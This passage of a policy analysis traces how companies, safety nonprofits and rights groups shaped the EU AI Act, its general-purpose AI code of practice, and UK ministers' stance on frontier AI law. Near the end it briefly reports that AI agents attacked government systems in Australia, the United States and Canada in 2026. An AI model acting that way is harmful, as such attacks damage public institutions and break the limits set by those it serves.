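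The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate other models and change the threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The code of practice gives more detail on how developers can meet these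 duties.

### Who can claim each clause

The published documents show what groups sent to the negotiators, but not what persuaded them. For every clause below, there is therefore only indirect evidence on the fourth question, what moved the decision-makers.

The Future of Life Institute had asked for the Act to cover general-purpose AI before the French draft of June 2022, and the text then moved towards its request. ALLAI, Voss, rights groups and some governments were pushing for the same thing. The institute probably helped, as Zenner's comment suggests, but the clause might well have been added without it.

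The AI Now Institute published a brief against the disclaimer exception two months before the Parliament voted to delete it. The Future of Life Institute's July paper came a month after the vote, so it could at most have helped keep the exception out of the final deal.

Google accepted the duties on documentation and information for customers in 2022, and Microsoft accepted the Parliament's version of them. The duties met so little opposition that no group can be credited with securing them.

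Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral all opposed the Parliament's version of the training-data summary, but the final Act requires a broader one, even for open-source models. This is good evidence that companies did not get everything they wanted. The Future of Life Institute supported the Parliament's article as a whole but did not single out this duty in July, so pressure from authors and artists more likely explains why the duty survived.

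The Future Society asked for a stricter category with a compute threshold before the Spanish government consulted the other delegations, and the final text came close to its plan. It may have influenced the clause, but the evidence does not show that it did, since Microsoft wanted something similar and the Parliament already had the idea of a "large training run". The Future of Life Institute cannot take credit for the stricter category because it had argued against the distinction. The final threshold of 10^25 was closer than the 10^26 in the Commission's draft to the 10^24 that Riesgos Catastróficos Globales wanted.

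In October, Bas complained that no version of the Act did enough about models after their release, and he named incident reporting as a gap. The final text added an incident reporting requirement for models with systemic risk. His complaint may not have prompted this, because the drafts already required incident reporting for high-risk systems and negotiators could have copied the duty from there.

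The Future of Life Institute had wanted compulsory outside testing since May 2022, and the Parliament's text included a role for independent experts. Microsoft asked governments to remove that role, Google called compulsory external testing unworkable, and the US government suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act allows developers to do the testing themselves. This is the industry's clearest win, though France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Act to require even less.

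The final Act does not include know-your-customer checks, even though a safety nonprofit supported them. According to Brakel and Uuk, Microsoft had also proposed a version of the checks, and OpenAI had supported the idea.

The Parliament proposed an AI Office, and the Future of Life Institute wanted it to be an independent agency. The Commission instead set it up inside one of its own departments.

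Mistral's strongest claim to have influenced the Act is the partial exemption for open-source models, since the Parliament had refused an exemption in June 2023 and the final text included one. But Google had asked for an exemption in June 2022, before Mistral existed, and French and German industry groups had also backed the idea.

Google asked for a code of practice in October 2023, and France, Germany and Italy wanted codes to replace binding rules. The Act provides for a code, but the underlying duties are binding.

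## Drafting the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves open which risks they must check and who should check them. The code of practice settles those details. Signing it is voluntary, but *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The drafters published three versions before the final one, so anyone can see how a clause changed between drafts, which was not possible with the Act's closed trilogues.

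### The thirteen drafters

On 30 July 2024 the Commission's AI Office invited companies, academics and civil society groups to take part in drafting the code. About 1,000 participants joined a plenary with four working groups, attended online meetings and commented on each draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. The drafts came out in November 2024, on 19 December and on 11 March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final code came out on 10 July.

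The participants could comment on the text but did not vote on it. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write it and required, among other things, that they have no financial interest in the outcome.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante, a Spanish AI research institute); Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford); Céline Castets-Renard (University of Ottawa) |
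| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford); Alexander Zacherl (independent) |
| 3. Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center); Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
| 4. Companies' internal governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Anka Reuel (Stanford); Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI) |

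Working groups 2 to 4 wrote the safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk. At least five of its nine drafters had a background in catastrophic risk. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, and Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a Berlin nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause. None of the code's thirteen drafters came from a rights group, although Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had long criticised the power of technology companies.

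Serving as drafters probably gave people from the safety camp more influence over the code than any submission could have. These roles also do not have to be listed in the EU register. However, no public record shows who wrote which sentence, and drafters do not necessarily promote their employers' views.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper by industry lobbyists in the German lobbying register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". This is misleading, because most of the thirteen people who led them worked at universities, but it fits Anderljung and Privitera.

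### Few companies, better access

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The European Commission announced this at the outset, on the grounds that the code was mainly addressed to providers. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the watchdog groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, drew on interviews and leaked papers. It found that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of a reported list of those invited to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app, where other participants voted the questions up or down. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not speak or post comments. The Commission had promised everyone minutes of the provider workshops, but the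 watchdogs' sources said they never received them. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19.

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the numbers. Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, estimated in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that industry made up about 20% of participants. She warned that a code written against industry would have no legitimacy. But since nobody voted on the text, being outnumbered hurt the companies little, and regular meetings with the drafters mattered more than a large delegation.

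In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same channels. His account is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops that the Commission had announced.

The companies' best bargaining tool was the option not to sign, because a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta said in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had been meeting the Commission separately and had exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz is a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which wanted a strict code, so the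 accusation comes from an interested party. They also pointed out that the Commission could give the code general validity without the companies' signatures.

### Three clauses, four versions

| Version | Risks that signatories must always assess | Outside evaluation before release | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Sufficient testing by independent experts | Reasonable checks on datasets acquired from others |
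| Second draft, December 2024 | Discrimination still included; a separate list of optional risks added | Only in the cases left over by a decision tree | Checks on others' datasets; ban on infringing uses |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moved to the optional list | Narrower duty | "Reasonable efforts" on both |
| Final code, July 2025 | Weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Expected, with two main exceptions | No check on others' datasets; safeguards against infringing output |

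"Weapons" here means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

#### Mandatory risks

The first draft required signatories to consider risks from weapons and loss of control, and the final code still does, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Large-scale illegal discrimination is no longer on the mandatory list. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft, commenting on the second draft, asked in identical words for discrimination to become optional. The watchdogs infer that the two companies coordinated, though both could also have copied a trade association's text. The third draft made the change, requiring signatories to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

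The companies made their request before the change, and the text adopted it in full, but it is less clear that they caused the change. The drafters explained that the rest of the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Services Act dealt with such risks better. They also required a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, a condition that comes from the Act's own definition of systemic risk. That condition counts against including discrimination, since a small, weak model can discriminate too. But the Act's preamble also names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models, so the law did not force the drafters to demote them.

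Rights groups rejected the explanation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing EU law does not cover the rights risks from the models themselves. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers, which suggests that greater capability can make discrimination worse.

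A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), said that in practice outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify, and that the company could decline to tell the European firms building on its model about any other risk. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

The final code requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This can bring discrimination back into scope, but each company decides whether it qualifies as a systemic risk.

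The safety nonprofits did better, for several possible reasons. People who shared their concerns held drafting posts. Large developers had already promised, in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, to test for severe risks, and the code's first draft listed those commitments among its sources. Google and OpenAI therefore had to do little new when weapons and loss of control stayed in the code. Some companies objected. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, criticised the selected risks in its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, as it had since the first.

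Safety advocates also lost some of what they wanted. The first draft listed the automation of AI research as a separate risk, but it is not among the four risks in the final code.

Two days after publication, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the final chapter as likely to make companies' practices safer. AI Frontiers belongs to the Center for AI Safety, a safety nonprofit, and rights groups had spent months protesting against the text it praised. Caroli had already described safety nonprofits and rights groups as separate factions, alongside a third made up of authors, publishers and other copyright holders. Their priorities differed, but while Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be removed, nothing in the drafts or the leaked papers suggests that safety nonprofits did.

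#### Outside evaluation

Safety nonprofits and rights groups largely agreed in wanting outside evaluation, which industry opposed. The first draft would have had companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by the AI Office or suitable third parties. Companies said this was burdensome and went beyond the Act, which lets developers do their own testing. The second draft kept outside assessment only for cases identified by a decision tree, and its drafters stressed that this assessment was not a form of official pre-approval.

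Industry lobbyists wanted further cuts. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another unsigned paper in the German register, they objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets. They preferred research after release and "bug bounties", which reward outsiders for finding faults. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the third draft narrowed the duty again and removed the performance indicators that companies had complained about.

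The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) still requires companies to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched in good time and found nobody suitable. This is close to the third-party testing that the Future of Life Institute had requested in its 2025 entry in the German register.

The code goes further than the Act, where the institute had lost the argument, but is weaker than the first draft, so whether this counts as a success depends on the baseline. The institute was defending a clause that the drafters had written seven months before its German entry. It also had an industry ally in Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favoured compulsory assessment too.

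#### Copyright

Companies fought hardest over copyright. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) told developers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for someone else's dataset, and to document their data sources for the AI Office. Google and Microsoft argued that such measures reversed the burden of proof. The unsigned paper on the second draft contains the same argument in nearly the same words, so it may come from one of them and should not count as a third source.

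In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, written while the second draft was current, lobbyists asked for due diligence to be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft adopted the phrase. Developers would now "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about others' datasets, and reasonable efforts to limit infringing output replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model. But "reasonable efforts" is standard legal language, and the first draft already used "reasonable" several times. The stronger evidence of influence is that all the changes suited the companies.

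The final text dropped the check on others' datasets. But developers must now put safeguards in their models against infringing output, and open-source developers, whom the third draft had exempted, must warn users against infringing uses, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes. The European Writers' Council had wanted a title-by-title list of the works used in training and did not get one. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had already left the drafting in protest.

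### The consultants

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Insiders told the watchdogs that the three managed participants, prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies that the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, which charges them €15,000 to €30,000 a year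 and gives them a say in its research priorities.

In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, arguing that the Commission should have rejected the contractors. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that the tender barred conflicting interests that might harm the work. Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, was more cautious, saying that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict but may be politically problematic.

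Summarising hundreds of comments gives a contractor some power, because a busy drafter may read only the summary. Showing that the contractors used this power would require comparing the summaries with the original comments, but the Commission has not published the summaries. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and CEPS and Intellera did not reply to the watchdogs.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published an answer to this complaint. In 2026 The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed three open AI inquiries, none about the consultants. One followed a separate complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory about how the Commission oversees the writing of AI standards. Another, opened in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained, concerns exceptions the code allegedly allows to the Act's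 requirement that developers record how much energy their models use. In the *Summary*, industry lobbyists had called detailed energy disclosure disproportionate.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission and a board of national representatives confirmed the code as an adequate way to comply with the Act. The first list of signatories came out on 1 August 2025 and had 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21, so at least five early signatories were no longer listed.

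| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

Apple, SoftBank and Hugging Face were among the companies invited to the provider workshops, but none is on the list of signatories. A company may be absent because it has no model that the rules cover, rather than because it refused to sign. The big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also missing.

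xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). For xAI at least, the chapter on catastrophic risk was the easiest to accept. Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which had campaigned against binding rules for these models in 2023, signed everything. The US government, which had lobbied the Commission against the code in April, accused it of forcing American companies to sign.

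### The 2026 delay

The Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act in November 2025. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), six days before most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Rules | Date in the original Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education, biometrics and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
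| High-risk systems built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Watermarks that identify AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for products is one year, because the Act had set 2027 as the date. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives August 2026 as the old date for products too, which would make the delay two years.

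The US government had pressed for a pause in spring 2025, and the heads of leading European companies had asked for a two-year halt that July. European Digital Rights and other rights groups opposed the postponement. Companies got a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems, 12 months for those in products, and no delay for general-purpose models. The Commission had proposed delaying the watermark rules until February 2027, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the legislators brought the date forward to December 2026.

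According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules applied. The standards were late, so the Commission might have proposed a delay even without lobbying. There is no evidence that the company engineers who help write the standards delayed them on purpose. The same reasoning explains why the rules for general-purpose models kept their date, since by November 2025 those rules already applied and companies had the code to help them comply.

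The new law gives rights campaigners a gain on child sexual abuse material but a larger loss on discrimination. Civil society groups had protested when the third draft of the code made measures against such material voluntary, and the Act itself will now ban AI systems that produce it. The code's drafters had justified making coverage of discrimination optional partly by pointing to the Act's rules for AI systems, which include rules for software that screens job applicants. Those rules will not apply until December 2027, so until then anyone whom such software rejects unfairly must rely on equality and data protection law.

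## Ministers, advisers and the law the UK has not passed

Britain has no frontier AI bill, so researchers cannot compare drafts with what lobbyists asked for. The evidence of influence is thinner than in Brussels and consists of whom ministers met, whom they hired and what they announced afterwards. It suggests that in 2023 a few people with access to the prime minister and the technology secretary mattered more than the 409 replies to the white paper consultation. Those few people helped to shape new institutions, but neither they nor later campaigners have obtained a law on frontier models.

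### How the government changed its tone

In its March 2023 white paper, the government promised a "pro-innovation" approach. By 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was warning that humanity could lose control of a "superintelligence", an AI far more capable than people, and that this could end in extinction (Heale 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*).

In April ministers announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which was originally meant to build up British AI as much as to make it safe. On 10 May the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, met Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The meeting appears in the quarterly list published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2023). Two weeks later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement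 mentioned "existential threats". DeepMind's Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed such a threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including the three chief executives Sunak had just met. A day later, Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) contrasted the statement with a government that was still "keenly light touch". In June, on a trip to Washington, Sunak announced the AI Safety Summit. Policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

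The Center for AI Safety probably made the fear front-page news, but the heads of three companies and a famous scientist had already raised similar fears with ministers in private. The timing fits the idea that the nonprofit changed the prime minister's mind, though it is much harder to say whether Sunak would have held the summit without its statement.

### The taskforce's advisers

In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race towards "God-like AI". He had also invested in the AI company Anthropic.

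In September the body, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, announced a seven-member advisory board. Two members had clear links to the safety camp. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Yoshua Bengio, later a drafter of the EU code, had signed the extinction statement. Three members were national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and one was a senior doctor. The seventh was Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, who helped lead preparations for the summit.

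The taskforce also named four partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and the evaluations team of Christiano's own nonprofit. Christiano's organisation was therefore working for the body he advised. On 28 September the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met Jade Leung, according to DSIT. Leung had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then at OpenAI, and later became chief technology officer of the institute that replaced the taskforce.

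On 14 September 2023 POLITICO published an article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" (*Archives for Laurie Clarke*). By December the online magazine spiked (2023) was making a stronger claim, "The weirdos have captured Westminster". It pointed to money from Moskovitz and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud.

The appointments support the milder version of this claim. People from safety nonprofits helped to decide what the taskforce studied, which they could not have done by replying to a consultation. The stronger version has problems. Funding a nonprofit does not amount to choosing a government's advisers, and national security officials had more seats on the board than safety researchers did. The company chiefs had reached Sunak before the taskforce had a chair. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank outside the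 safety camp, also wanted something similar, and in June 2023 it proposed a state laboratory called Sentinel to research and test advanced models.

### Bletchley and the institute

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He largely succeeded, as the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed on 1 November refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also mentions bias, privacy and fairness, which rights groups had wanted on the agenda.

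The official guest list included safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center, as well as Open Philanthropy, which had funded several of them. It also included rights groups and critics of industry, among them the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects people.

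The summit's most lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's staff and work. It tests powerful models that companies voluntarily let it access, but it cannot block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. Sunak wanted it that way, and in the speech in which he warned of extinction, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The change suited safety nonprofits much better than rights groups, but it also suited security officials and pleased a US administration that disliked talk of bias. I would not credit the nonprofits with the change, because nothing public shows they asked for it.

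### Counting the meetings

The table below uses DSIT's lists to compare the camps' access to ministers in two samples. The first is October 2023, when DSIT ministers held 33 meetings about the coming summit and one large round table on frontier AI safety (DSIT, 2024). The second is every AI-related meeting that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held from October to December 2025 (DSIT, 2026). Each entry counts once, however many guests came.

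| Camp | Summit meetings, October 2023 | AI minister's meetings, October–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade bodies | 25 | 48 |
| Universities and researchers | 3 | 9 |
| Rights, consumer and community voices | 4 | 0 |
| Safety nonprofits | 0 | 1 |
| Others or unidentified | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 62 |

Industry had about three-quarters of the meetings in both samples, slightly more than its share of European Parliament members' AI meetings in 2023. The only safety nonprofit was the Center for AI Safety, which met Narayan on 7 October 2025. Only one of his 62 meetings, with OpenAI, had AI regulation among its stated purposes. More than a dozen were about infrastructure such as chips and data centres.

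UKBlackTech, which promotes diversity in the technology industry, is counted among the community voices but could also be counted as industry. The 2025 sample leaves out Narayan's meetings on online safety, where he met children's charities. It also leaves out other ministers' meetings, such as the one the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had with the Trades Union Congress about AI and jobs that October.

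The table's figure for safety nonprofits in 2023 is zero, even though critics thought these groups were at their most powerful then. They were still invited to round tables. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, was one of more than 100 guests at the frontier safety round table, and Donelan met Bengio on the same day. In August she had invited the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, to a round table with six other bodies, including the Trades Union Congress. Anthropic had its own meeting that day, and DeepMind had had one five days earlier. The safety camp's influence in 2023 seems to have come from jobs inside government, which meeting lists don't record.

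Journalists and campaigners have made their own counts for the Labour government:

- The investigative outlet Democracy for Sale found 161 meetings with large technology companies from July to December 2024, about six a week. Of these, 90 were with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, according to The Citizens' *Starmer’s race to AI-fy public services* (2025). The Citizens describes these as ministers' meetings, but City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* says the total includes senior civil servants.
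- Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, used the public lists to count Kyle's meetings with people close to the sector or representing it. They found 28 in six months, nearly 70% more often than Donelan.
- Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven US companies, or executives representing them, in January to March 2025.
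- In the separate lists for senior officials, UKTN (2025) found at least eight DSIT meetings with Google in the last quarter of 2024, more than with any other company.

These counts cover technology policy in general, including cloud contracts and online safety, and exclude nonprofits. They show that companies had a great deal of access but not how it compared with anyone else's. According to City AM, Kyle defended meeting technology companies as "how you deliver value for the public".

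### What the lists leave out

Freedom-of-information requests have revealed details of meetings whose listed purpose can be as brief as "To discuss AI". Anthropic met Kyle in each of the first three months of 2025, and Tech.eu obtained papers showing that they discussed AI's energy demands and the future of the AI summits (*Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1*, 2025). Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reported that Kyle had asked a Google boss to "sense check" AI policy. Asking for such advice invites influence, although the request alone doesn't show what Google changed. DSIT (2025) withheld part of the information when it released the briefings for some of Kyle's meetings, so the disclosed record is still incomplete.

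Political advisers rarely appear in the lists, which is a bigger gap. The Guardian found that Varun Chandra, a business adviser in Downing Street, held 16 undisclosed meetings with executives of six large US technology companies between October 2024 and October 2025. The topics included AI and regulatory changes. The department's list for spring 2025 does name him once, as a guest at an AI round table with Google, Microsoft and others, because Kyle was also there (DSIT, 2025). Nobody has published a similar investigation of advisers' contacts with safety nonprofits, so those could be undercounted too.

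The lists also come out late. The one for January to March 2026 was published on 3 July, according to DSIT's index. At that pace, the meetings behind the government's autumn 2026 decisions will become public in about March 2027.

### Labour's promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim that July but did not name a bill. In November Kyle said he would legislate within a year, mainly to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute independence from ministers.

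Safety nonprofits had wanted something like this, and on paper it was their best result in Britain. But while largely the same people had access to ministers, ministers now wanted something different from them. That same month, Hassabis addressed Keir Starmer's cabinet. He had briefed Sunak about the existential threat in 2023, but now, according to the New Statesman, he presented AI as a solution to a government short of money. Clifford, who had helped to run the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy that the government adopted in January 2025. In the week before it came out, Kyle discussed its aims with Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google, according to DSIT (2025).

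The bill then fell behind schedule. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. The British press reported soon afterwards that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. That summer ministers put it off again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. In September Narayan joined David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, and six companies at a round table on the UK-US technology partnership (DSIT 2025). Ministers seem to have been avoiding a quarrel rather than obeying an American demand, though the two would be hard to tell apart from outside.

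Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI meanwhile offered cooperation instead of legislation, signing memoranda of understanding with the government in 2025. None of the memoranda binds a company as the manifesto had promised, and each gives ministers an investment or public service project that they might lose in a dispute with the company.

### The reasons given in 2026

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in 2026, told his party conference that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to work towards a "global code" on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that this work would come before any dedicated UK law on AI.

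Narayan gave a different reason. He said that building a frontier language model in Britain was already illegal under copyright law, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to lawyers, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. In the closest test case, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that the manifesto's promise concerned the companies behind the most powerful models, most of which are trained abroad and used in Britain, and copyright law does little about the safety of those models.

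On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a third reason. Frontier models come first from the United States and later from China, he said, and a British law that cut off the country's access to them "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he was rejecting calls for compulsory independent testing. He spoke after a week of AI warnings from the intelligence service MI6 and from Burnham himself (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*).

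I doubt that a testing duty much like the EU's would make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google leave Britain. All three still sell their models in the EU, where the law requires developers to test the most powerful ones, and all three signed the code of practice. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London. Reynolds does have a point, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and Meta has held models back from Europe over regulation. But I think a ban or a cap on capabilities would be a far bigger risk, so Reynolds's argument is stronger against what some campaigners want than against what Labour promised.

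### Campaigners and Parliament

ControlAI, a safety nonprofit based in London, has focused on Parliament. It aims to prohibit the development of superintelligence (ControlAI, *Superintelligent AI*). In December 2025 it coordinated a call by scores of parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel had a bill to ban superintelligence, one of several such bills in Britain and the United States. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

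Seventy members are about 5% of the two Houses, and bills from ordinary MPs rarely pass without government help. ControlAI can fairly say that an idea few MPs had heard of in 2023 now has a bill and a block of supporters, though events also helped. Breese describes the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, and reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada.

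That same month, Parliament's joint committee on human rights called, for other reasons, for a comprehensive AI bill with a new statutory oversight regime, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). A minister who wants to wait can point out that the people calling for a law disagree about what it should do.

In October 2026 the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause is closer to Labour's original promise than anything else ministers have put forward, though Reynolds's warning about losing access would seem to apply to it too. ControlAI had asked for a ban, so the clause is not its policy. The attacks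 by AI agents that autumn are a more likely cause, and would also explain why the power was added to a cyber security bill.

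## Funded staff and expert advice in Washington

In Washington, nonprofits have organised a way for technical experts to move into government jobs, as safety researchers did in Britain in 2023. They recruit the experts, pay their salaries and lend them to congressional offices and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. Technology companies help pay for similar placements.

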